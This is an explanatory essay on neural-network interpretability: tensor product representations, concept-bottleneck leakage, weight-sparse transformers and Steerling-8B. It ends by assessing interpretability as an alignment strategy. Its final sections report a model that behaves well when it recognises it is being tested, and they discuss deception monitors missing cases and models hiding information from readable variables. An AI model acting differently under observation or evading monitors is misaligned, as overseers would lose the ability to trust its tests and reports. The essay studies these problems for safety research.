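$$(\text{birds}-\text{dogs})\otimes(1,0) = (\text{birds}-\text{dogs})\otimes(1,-1) + (\text{birds}-\text{dogs})\otimes(0,1)$$

Under the alternative roles, the same numbers represent replacing dogs with birds in both. The network's response is the same under either reading, so it supports both equally.

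### Pairs that the fit has not seen

An edit needs a vector for the new binding, such as "clever" as an adjective of the object. If the data used to fit the TPR included that pair, the TPR could have memorised a vector for it. The experiments in the previous section rule this out for most of the networks by testing pairs left out of that data.

McCoy and colleagues compare the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a network copies lists of letters and the input is A M C D Q W, where A, C and D are new to the TPR in those places. Even without any systematic binding, the TPR could place M, Q and W correctly, leaving A, C and D for the other three places. Those letters can be arranged in 3! = 6 ways, so a guess would be right one time in six. With $n$ new pairs, the baseline is $1/n!$, which is less than 1% for five pairs. The three language models in the previous section scored far above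 this baseline.

These pairs were new to the TPR, but the network had been trained on them. The test therefore shows that the network's vectors are systematic for combinations in its training data. It doesn't show that the network can process new combinations, which other researchers have often found networks do badly. For example, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" is only ever a subject often make errors when it is an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for the combinations it includes. If so, edits that work on familiar inputs may fail on unusual ones.

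### Probes, features and patches from one fit

Zhang and McCoy asked whether role-filler structure can explain why several other interpretability methods work. They fitted a TPR to each of six models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". Three were embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into a single vector, and three were language models. For the language models, they used the vector at the full stop.

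They measure the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the vectors that the TPR reproduces. It was above 0.90 for all the embedding models and above 0.60 for all the language models. They think the language models may score lower because nothing in their training requires the full stop to summarise the sentence.

A modest $R^2$ doesn't necessarily mean that the TPR misses something important. For the small networks that copy or reverse digits, $R^2$ averaged about 0.94, but substitution accuracy was 99.97%, so the missing 6% of the variation hardly affected the output. $R^2$ doesn't show whether the missing variation affects the output of the language models.

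Zhang and McCoy calculated a linear probe from each fit instead of training one. They inverted the TPR's linear map, unbound the role and compared the result with the known fillers. The calculated probes did about as well as trained ones, and in the digit networks both kinds did badly at the same positions.

They constructed sparse autoencoders in a similar way, with one feature for each pair of a word and a role, such as "actor as subject". These reproduced the models' vectors with an average $R^2$ of 0.96, slightly below that of trained autoencoders. This figure isn't comparable with the $R^2$ of the TPR itself, because an autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce, while the TPR receives only three words and their roles. The constructed features also distinguished almost perfectly between sentences with and without a given word-role pair. In all six models, they did this better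 than the features of trained autoencoders, but those autoencoders were trained without information about which pairs to detect.

Probes and autoencoders show only what a vector contains. To test what the models use, Zhang and McCoy applied *activation patching*, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. For example, the model should continue the prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" with "linguist". A second prompt is the same but has "actor" in place of "linguist". If copying a vector from the first run into the second makes the model answer "linguist", that vector carries the relevant information.

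The usual method needs a run for each prompt. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the vector for one prompt from that for the other:

$$h_{\text{actor}} \approx h_{\text{linguist}} - W\big((f_{\text{linguist}}-f_{\text{actor}})\otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

They compared the effects of calculated and ordinary patches at every layer and at 14 positions in the prompt. The correlations were 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS-20b. Both kinds of patch showed information moving from the subject in early layers to the end of the prompt in later ones.

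These correlations are striking, but they are limited evidence for roles. The researchers specified the roles in advance and used a fixed template, so "subject" could equally mean "second word". They did this because they wanted to study how the models store information whose content was already known. The sentences also contain only 82 different nouns and verbs in three roles, while the TPRs used for patching have fillers with 128 entries and roles with four. All the fillers can therefore be linearly independent, and so can all the roles. In that case, the linear map can give every word-role pair any vector, like the lookup table in the previous section. The patching results show that replacing the subject changes the vectors in much the same way whatever the rest of the sentence is, but they don't show that the models build "actor as subject" from a reusable vector for "actor" and another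 for "subject". An exploratory experiment, in which the fit extended to word-role pairs left out of its training, is better evidence of that.

### Whether a flexible mapping would always succeed

All these experiments use a mapping between the network's vectors and a set of roles. If the mapping is flexible enough, an edit can succeed regardless of how the network works internally. Suppose a network gives every input a different vector. An analyst could use a mapping that looks up which input a vector came from, changes a word in that input, and returns the network's vector for the changed input. Every edited vector would then work as well as the changed input itself, whether the roles were "subject" and "object" or something absurd, such as "word before a long word".

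The main reply is that a TPR followed by a linear map is much less flexible than this. With roles based on position from the left, for example, it has to satisfy

$$T(\text{QMZ}) - T(\text{QS}) + T(\text{VS}) = T(\text{VMZ})$$

because the Q and the S cancel out, leaving V in first place, M in second and Z in third. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network is under no obligation to obey such equations, so a TPR can fail.

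Many role schemes failed, including position from the left for networks that reverse lists and every hand-made scheme for SCAN. The TPR fitted to McCoy and colleagues' artificial encoder with random vectors also failed on new pairs, as it should have. These failures make the successes more meaningful because they show that the method often fails when the roles are wrong or the network lacks systematic binding.

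The evidence is also stronger because the TPRs were trained only to reproduce the network's vectors, and the edits were then derived from the fitted TPRs. Some other methods train the mapping directly to make interventions succeed, which gives the mapping more opportunity to find an artificial solution.

The reply is weaker when the role and filler vectors are large compared with the number of words and roles, as in Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment, so tests on new pairs matter more there. On arithmetic in GPT-OSS, for example, replacement and edits both worked well, but the results for new pairs were not clearly better than the baseline.

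A more basic objection is that even a perfect fit would describe only the network's vectors. McCoy and colleagues leave open how networks produce these structures and how later layers process them. The edits do show that later layers respond predictably to the bindings, which a good fit alone would not show. But a network could respond this way without any separate step that binds or unbinds.

McCoy and colleagues also take the failed edits as evidence that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic, arguing that a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. They may be right, but the failures could have other causes. GPT-OSS makes mistakes on these tasks even without edits, especially on syllogisms. The part of the vector that the TPR misses stays in place during an edit and may still reflect the old input. The researchers may also have chosen roles that only approximate the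 ones the model uses.

### Edits on built-in roles

Roles should be easier to edit in an explicit-binding network, because the role vector is already separate and needs no fitted approximation. Yet the studies that labelled the roles of TPRN, the captioning network, the TP-Transformer and the summariser do not report exchanging role vectors and checking how the output changed. Palangi and colleagues found only a correlation between one of TPRN's symbols and wrong answers. Sun and colleagues exchanged fillers between pictures in their network with built-in roles, but only as part of its training. The strongest causal evidence about roles therefore comes from networks without built-in binding.

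The TP-Transformer would be a good place to start, because its labels lead to exact predictions. In (3/5)/(2/7), which equals 21/10, the 7 belongs in the numerator of the result. A researcher could replace the 7's role vector with one from a digit in a denominator. If the label is right and the network relies on the role, the answer should change to 3/70. As a control, the researcher could use the role vector of another digit that belongs in a numerator, which should leave the answer unchanged. If the control also changes the answer, the role vectors probably carry content, or the swap has disrupted the network.

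If exchanging the roles didn't change the answer, the result would be harder to interpret. Schlag and colleagues labelled the roles of only one head, and other heads may encode the same distinction. The researcher would have to exchange the roles in every head that encodes it before concluding that the network doesn't use them.

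## Information that travels outside the labelled roles

Swapping the role vectors in every head of the TP-Transformer might not change its answer, because information can also bypass the roles. Each layer passes on the state from which it computed the roles, and later layers can get the same information from that state. Someone who read only the roles would then describe the problem correctly but miss the numbers that determine the answer.

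Such a reading fails the test of *completeness*, which one can state precisely for a list of labels. Let $L$ be the labels that a person reads, such as "role 9, symbol 27" for each word, and let $\hat Y$ be the network's output. Completeness requires

$$H(\hat Y \mid L) = 0$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In other words, two inputs with the same labels must always lead to the same output. If two equally common inputs share their labels but get different answers, the labels are missing one bit.

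A person who reads a short list of labels may miss some of the information in the vectors the network computes with, and the useful question is how much. A printout of every number in a layer would include all of that layer's information without explaining how the network works.

### Small weights on other roles

In TPRN, the question-answering network, each word has a mixture of 20 roles. A reader who notes only the largest role learns at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. The 20 attention values can carry much more. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be $2^{20}$ possible patterns, which is 20 bits.

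Palangi and colleagues relied on small values for some of their own labels. Their cut-off for the plural role was 0.25, so a word with 0.9 for another role and 0.3 for this one would count as plural, but someone who noted only its largest role would miss that. The rescaling also hides the overall size of a word's attention values. If all 20 values double, the rescaled values stay the same, but the vector that later layers receive becomes twice as long.

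The mixtures in Jiang and colleagues' summariser are much closer to a single role, but a later layer can still amplify a difference of one or two percent. This amplification is probably unnecessary, since the network computes the role weights from the filler, which it also passes on.

A direct test would round every mixture of roles in the trained network to its largest role and count how many outputs change. Rounding lowered the accuracy of ROLE's approximations, although retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. The studies of TPRN and the summariser report no such test.

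### Paths around the binding

Transformers have *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. The TP-Transformer keeps them. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its attention layer turns the state $z_t$ into

$$z_t' = z_t + \sum_h \left[ W_h\,(\bar v_t^h \odot r_t^h) + b_h \right]$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $\bar v_t^h$ is the filler and $r_t^h$ is the role. If every role vector were zero, the sum would be a constant, and $z_t$ would still reach the next layer intact. Part of $z_t$ may have gone through a binding in an earlier layer, but part of it comes from the original input and has never had a role.

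Soulos and colleagues added another residual connection to their translation network because multiplication makes training difficult. The derivative of $\bar v \odot r$ with respect to the filler is $r$. When $r$ is near zero, changing the filler hardly changes the output, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve the filler.

The summariser has a similar connection, which adds the unbound filler $F$ to its binding with the role $R$:

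$$R \odot F + F = (R + 1) \odot F$$

The derivative with respect to the filler is now $R+1$, which is not zero when $R$ is zero. The right-hand side shows that this is still a binding, with $R+1$ as the role, so a reader who has both vectors misses no information. But the role is now an optional adjustment to the filler. If $R$ is close to zero, the result is close to the filler alone, and the layer works like one in an ordinary Transformer.

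The summariser's filler also includes the word's previous state, because the residual connection around attention comes before the binding. The roles and fillers together therefore contain all the information at that point in the encoder, the part that reads the article. But this is only because the filler can contain anything, and nobody has labelled everything in it.

### Layers without labels

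Binding is one of six layers in TPRN. Some of the later layers are LSTMs that read the passage in order. The binding layer gives them one vector per word, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would arrive as different sequences even if every word had the same role. The LSTMs could then use word order to determine who is chasing whom. A list of each word's symbol and role, in order, might therefore determine the answer without explaining how the network reached it.

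Other parts of the TP-Transformer are also unlabelled. Schlag and colleagues clustered the role vectors of only one of the encoder's 48 heads. Each layer also has a feed-forward network with 2,048 units, which processes the result of the binding. When Schlag and colleagues cut each of these networks to 512 units, accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points on familiar types of problem and stayed at 54.7% on problems designed to go beyond the training data. An ordinary Transformer with nearly 50% more weights than the reduced TP-Transformer did slightly better on the familiar problems and slightly worse on the others. Many of the unlabelled parts can therefore be removed with a modest loss of accuracy, but nobody has checked whether the roles explain more of what remains.

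### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied completeness most thoroughly in *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts that people have named and then predict the answer from those concepts. In an x-ray example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one part of the model predicts concepts such as "bone spurs", and another uses only these predictions to grade the severity of arthritis. A doctor should be able to see why the model gave a grade, and to change the grade by correcting a concept.

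The concept predictions are usually *soft*, meaning scores such as 0.83 instead of yes or no. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that such scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They trained a network on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Half of the digits were odd, so the correct concept values could support only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

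The first network was not trained to help with this task, since its training ended before the task was introduced. Its scores still carried the information because a score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and different digits lie at different distances. Soft role weights could leak information in the same way.

Training the two parts together encourages leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray models with only one of the usual ten concepts. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, hardly worse than the 0.42 with all ten. A predictor that received the true value of the single concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80.

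A model can predict every concept correctly and still leak other information through its concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained on pictures of simple shapes. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model remained perfect, while the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The part of that model that computes answers from the scores depended on details unrelated to the concepts' meanings. By the same reasoning, a role that matches "subject" perfectly may also carry other information that later layers use.

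They measure leakage for concept $i$ as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the concept's true value, $\hat c_i$ the model's prediction and $y$ the correct answer. The score is zero if the prediction says no more about the answer than the true value does.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to six kinds of concept bottleneck model. The three with *hard* concepts, which are strictly yes or no, leaked almost nothing, while the three with soft concepts leaked more. The table shows how often the models classified images correctly.

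| Images | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects and their parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| Objects and their parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a predictor that received the true concepts got about 12% right. So around 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy came from information that the concepts don't contain, even though these models predicted the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy. On the bird data, where the concepts are sufficient, using hard concepts did not reduce accuracy.

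A low leakage score can also mislead. CTL averages over concepts measured one at a time, so it can miss information that is spread thinly over 40 scores. It also misses information that never enters the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.05 to 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth, ECBM. It explains that ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Similarly, a residual connection in a binding network could carry information around the roles and leave their leakage score low.

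*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes the Minimal CBM as a remedy. An extra part of the model predicts each concept's internal representation from the concept's true value alone. If the prediction is accurate, the representation contains little else. Alshami and colleagues included this design among their soft models. It scored 72% on PartImageNet, so in their setup it still passed on a lot of extra information. On the birds, it predicted only 72% of concepts correctly, compared with 95% or 96% for the other models.

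### Where the comparison breaks down

People supplied a correct value for each concept for training, so anything beyond that value counts as extra information. Learned roles have no correct values, so what counts as extra depends on how the analyst labels the role. Suppose TPRN's role 9 has a slightly higher weight for "the" than for "a". That difference is leakage if the role means "determiner", but it is part of the meaning if the role marks how definite a noun phrase is. An analyst who finds extra information in a role can therefore always change the label to include it.

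The two designs also differ in that a bottleneck model's concepts are supposed to be sufficient for the answer, while roles are not, because fillers are supposed to carry the content. An experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this separate channel keeps content out of the roles. They left one of three relevant concepts unlabelled and added an unlabelled score to the model to give the missing concept a place of its own. The new score did not reliably represent that concept, and information about it still leaked into the scores for the other two.

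Leakage is probably at least as likely in learned roles as in concepts, because training with concept labels pushes each score towards its intended meaning, and nothing similar constrains learned roles. Role vectors can also hold more information than a single score. Parisini and colleagues describe bottleneck models that represent each concept with a vector, and cite an experiment in which such models identified birds about equally well after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. This is only an argument by analogy, since nobody has reported an equivalent measurement for a network with built-in roles.

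### What the remedies cost

*Hard selection* removes the small weights. It is difficult to train directly because a slight change in the weights usually doesn't change the selected role, and so provides no training signal. Alshami and colleagues also report optimisation difficulties in hard bottleneck models. The results for birds and PartImageNet show that the loss in accuracy depends on whether the available categories are sufficient. The evidence for binding networks is more encouraging. On a set of BBC news articles, Jiang and colleagues' nearly discrete roles gave summaries with a word-overlap score of 35.8, compared with 32.0 for continuous roles and 34.5 for an ordinary Transformer.

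Even strictly hard roles can carry more information than their labels suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of possible images at random, then trained networks to predict from these concepts whether a digit was even. With 100 concepts, accuracy was 78% for hard values and 92% for soft ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The summariser's roles can be combined in enough ways to carry about 45 bits per word in each layer, and a label such as "noun" would account for only a small part of that.

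*Discrete dictionaries* reduced errors on unfamiliar names. In the memory task that Park and colleagues used, their network did best when it built each vector from only two dictionary entries. They report that these entries and the vector added directly from the input complement each other in meeting the conditions for accurate unbinding, which suggests that the added vector contributes to that accuracy. They varied the dictionary's size and the number of entries chosen, but did not test the network without the added vector.

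Removing the bypasses would force information through the binding. It would probably also make the network harder to train, for the reason that Soulos and colleagues give, but they do not report how much worse their network trains without the extra connection. An easier first step would be to leave a trained network as it is and replace only the state that goes around one binding with the state from another input. If the answer stays the same, the bypass was not carrying anything essential, but if it changes, the roles and fillers at that layer are incomplete.

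Supervising the roles would give each one a meaning in advance, for example by training the network to reproduce a grammatical parser's output. Results from concept models suggest that this is not enough by itself to prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and that leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the list of concepts was incomplete.

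A stricter method trains the second part of the model on true concept values, so that it never learns to use anything else in the scores. In Margeloiu and colleagues' x-ray study, this raised the error only from 0.42 to 0.44 when all ten concepts were available. One could similarly train the later layers of a binding network on bindings built from the parser's roles. This would work well only if those roles covered the structure the task requires. If they were as inadequate as the 40 concepts in PartImageNet, the network would have to lose accuracy or get the missing information from the fillers.

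## Interpretability by design as an alignment strategy

All these remedies have drawbacks, and whether those are acceptable depends on why someone wants a readable network. One reason is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Developers mostly test alignment by watching what a model does, but a model can behave well in a test for reasons that won't hold later. If people could read a model's internal variables, they could check what it is computing before they trust it. *Interpretability by design* is the strategy of building models whose variables people can read, instead of searching for such variables after training.

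### Where the strategy comes from

The best-known argument for the strategy concerns courts and hospitals. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) criticises training an opaque model and then building a second model to explain it. Rudin argues that the second model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use it and discard the original. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%.

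An explanation may predict a model's outputs well but use different information from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may have used only those.

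Rudin recommends models with a restricted form, such as short lists of rules, which serve as their own explanations. She argues that this need not reduce accuracy. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it led her team to find and correct problems in the data. However, she makes her claim about accuracy mainly for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as ages and numbers of arrests. Language models receive raw text, and no known short list of rules can do tasks such as writing computer programs.

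Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, make a similar case for binding networks. They argue that the opacity of ordinary networks makes harmful behaviour, such as socially biased output, hard to control, and that networks with explicit roles and fillers are easier to understand and therefore easier to control. To show how an error can be diagnosed, they cite TPRN's confusion about the "Who" in "Doctor Who", an example that rests on very few cases. To show control, they cite an edit that changes "jump twice" to "jump thrice" inside the network that Soulos and colleagues studied. That network has no built-in binding, so the example supports analysing ordinary networks at least as much as building binding networks.

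Binding networks also follow Rudin's advice only in part. In a list of rules, a feature such as "age" already has its meaning before training starts. In TPRN, the roles are arbitrary until an analyst names them, so the label "determiner" for role 9 is a small post hoc explanation. The label is correct for 96% of the words that have the role, and Rudin's question about the remaining cases applies to it too.

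Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), from the company Guide Labs, make the most ambitious recent case for this strategy in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that any post hoc method may find something that only resembles an explanation, because developers train the model only to predict and nothing in that training gives it variables that people can interpret. They propose to work out the conditions a reliable explanation requires and train the model to satisfy them.

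### The argument for binding networks

For explicit-binding networks, the argument from readable variables to safer AI needs six premises:

1. The architecture exposes the roles and fillers.
2. They have meanings that people can state.
3. The network's output depends on them.
4. They omit nothing important.
5. All of this remains true in large and capable models.
6. What they reveal helps people judge whether a model is safe.

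*Exposure* is the easiest premise to defend, because a known part of the network computes the role vectors and nobody has to search for them. But finding a vector does not by itself identify a variable. The 20 roles of TPRN can be recombined into 20 others without changing what later layers receive, and each of the 64 entries of a TP-Transformer role can be rescaled. This objection is weaker for networks that nearly always select a single role, such as Jiang and colleagues' summariser.

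The best evidence that roles have meanings we can state is the TP-Transformer's distinction between numerators and denominators, which remains correct when one fraction is divided by another. Most other labels depend on a few words or examples. For safety, poor coverage is the more serious objection. If a network had a role for deception with the same accuracy and coverage as TPRN's predicate role, the role would usually be right when it appeared. But a monitor that relied on it would miss 24 of every 25 cases of deception, so reviewers could conclude almost nothing from the absence of an alarm.

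Edits to fitted roles in GPT-OSS changed its answers as predicted, which is strong evidence that its outputs depend on those roles. The labelled roles of binding networks have not been tested this way. Madsen and colleagues add that such a test should be run only on a network whose training prepared it for the intervention. Exchanging two role vectors might create a combination that the network has never processed, and it could then answer wrongly because the input was too unfamiliar, even if the role's label was correct.

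Residual connections and soft selection make it doubtful that roles and fillers capture everything important. One reply is that completeness may be too strict a requirement. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows that leaky concept models score no worse on the usual measures of interpretability, such as how accurately a model predicts its concepts. When the list of concepts is incomplete, leaky models may even score better. But according to the paper, these measures may not detect whether a model reasons from the concepts as an expert would.

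This reply is good enough for some uses. A doctor might accept a diagnosis that draws on more than the listed symptoms if it is more accurate. Someone checking for deception needs more than accuracy, because the computation that matters may be in the part that nobody reads. The problem could get worse if developers trained a model to keep its readable variables free of warning signs, because the model could learn to carry the same information in its unread parts.

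The premise about scale has little direct support. The networks with labelled roles are small and do narrow tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or solving arithmetic problems. Palangi and colleagues built a larger TPRN that matched an ordinary network on SQuAD, but they labelled roles only in the smaller one. The best reason for optimism comes from other readable designs, one of which has been scaled to eight billion parameters.

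### From grammar to goals

If a binding network met the first five conditions perfectly, its users could see which word is the subject of a sentence and which number belongs in a denominator, but it isn't obvious that they could learn anything about the model's goals from this.

Roles can matter for safety, because a monitor that looks for deception has to establish who is deceiving whom. Tensor products can also represent much more than grammar. Smolensky and colleagues give the example of a plan that contains smaller plans, which contain others. A network could in principle have a role for "current goal" and bind "finish the report" or "avoid being shut down" to it. If that role passed all five tests, it would be very useful.

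However, a role describes how content is arranged, not the model's beliefs or goals. A model that writes a spy novel may represent the spy as deceiving the poet without deceiving anyone itself. A model that represents a bank transfer as fraudulent might still write "The transfer is safe". "Transfer" is the subject and "safe" the predicate whether the sentence is honest or a lie, so even perfectly readable grammatical roles would not reveal the lie. To detect it, someone would have to compare the sentence with what the model represents as true, and then find out why the two differ.

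Labels for goals would also be much harder to check than labels for grammar. Researchers can check a supposed subject role against a parser's output and a supposed numerator role against the rules of arithmetic, but they have no similar reference for a model's goals. The tasks in the labelling studies also do little to encourage long-term goals or deception, so those studies couldn't have found roles for them even if binding were a good way to represent them.

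### Transformers with few connections

Other designs make different parts of a network readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models in which most connections have a strength of zero. After every training step, the researchers set all but the strongest connections to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

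They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

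The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

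This is better evidence of understanding than a match between a role and a category, because the explanation predicted an error that the researchers had not used to build it. Finding such errors before release is close to what a safety reviewer needs. But the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chose tasks that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many of the remaining weights people can interpret without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, found the text on which the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. If the rule is good, restoring the weight should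 recover most of the lost accuracy in the first case and little in the second.

The rules held up reliably on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps a lot, but about 85% or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable rule. Even a reliable rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

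Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They have not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They propose doing the same for a narrow set of safety-relevant behaviours, such as deception.

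### A language model with named concepts

Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B is much larger, with eight billion parameters. They first used an automated system to sort the topics of millions of documents into more than 33,000 named concepts, and to mark which concepts occur in each passage of the training text. They then placed a concept module between the end of the transformer and the step that chooses words. It divides the transformer's final vector $h$ into three parts:

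$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and $\hat u$ is a weighted sum for about three times as many concepts without names, which the model learns by itself. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two leave out. If $w_y$ is the model's vector for the word $y$, the score for that word is the sum of three dot products,

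$$s = s_{\text{named}} + s_{\text{unnamed}} + s_{\text{rest}}, \qquad s_{\text{named}} = w_y \cdot \hat k, \quad s_{\text{unnamed}} = w_y \cdot \hat u, \quad s_{\text{rest}} = w_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

so one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score. This exactness comes from arithmetic, however. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts would add up to $h$ even if every concept vector were random. What matters is how much the concepts contribute and whether their names are right. To encourage the model to use them, Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped the remainder during training.

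Two copies of Steerling would share a list of concepts because the concepts are named in advance, whereas two copies of TPRN might learn different roles. Leakage is still possible. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender, so its calculated contribution is correct but its label is incomplete.

They measure the share of the score that comes from concepts as

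$$\frac{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}|}{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}| + |s_{\text{rest}}|}$$

The average was 0.876 before instruction training, which teaches the model to follow requests, and 0.893 afterwards. But this measure counts named and unnamed concepts equally. If the remainder contributes 1 part in 10, the result is 0.9 whether the named concepts contribute 8 parts and the unnamed ones 1, or the reverse, although a person could understand far more of the model in the first case.

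Madsen and colleagues checked the concepts' labels by having a language model rate how well each label fits the words that its concept makes more likely. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. They also report a very low error, 0.002, for predicting which concepts occur in a passage, but this figure is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one passage. If ten were present, giving every concept the same small probability would produce an error of about 0.003.

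The most direct evidence of how much the concept module reduces capability comes from smaller models trained with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module changed the relation between computing power and prediction error by a small amount that did not appear to grow, and the measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. At eight billion parameters, the concept module makes up only about 4% of the model.

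Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six other models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used two to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance Steerling lost by being interpretable. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, while five other models scored between 27.9% and 55.4%. Instruction training also nearly doubled the measured overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes their contributions harder to separate.

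| Design | What people can read | Size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPRN, labelled version | 6 of 20 roles, to varying degrees | small | about 2.5 points on SQuAD |
| Weight-sparse transformers | circuits for simple Python tasks | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Steerling-8B | over 33,000 named concepts in the final vector | 8 billion parameters | small in controlled comparisons at smaller scale |

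Steerling is the best evidence that a fairly large language model can have a readable component. But its concepts describe only the last step before the model chooses words. An ordinary transformer does all the computation that leads to them, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. The named concepts are also mostly topics, so a truthful paragraph about a bank transfer and a deceptive one could have the same concepts, just as they could have the same grammatical roles.

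### Analysing models after training

The alternative is to train the most capable model possible and study it afterwards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive.

Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 show what such analysis can do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. It had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal vectors that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The original 0% was therefore not good evidence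 of alignment, though the 8% may not be the model's true rate outside tests, because subtracting a vector can disturb other behaviour too.

"This is a test" is also a variable that a designer might not think to include. It would not appear in a list of grammatical roles or in most lists of topics. With post hoc analysis, researchers can look for a variable once they suspect that it matters, but a designer who fixes the categories in advance has to anticipate it or hope that an unnamed category captures it.

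The DeepMind team has a more modest aim than Amodei's brain scan. It has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, although it doesn't rule out that others will succeed. It now starts with a specific safety problem and judges a method by measurable progress on a related task. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders without enough such tests. It had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Learned roles could likewise be readable without being more reliable.

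In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains his team's change of direction and points out that a simple subtraction worked better for Anthropic than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

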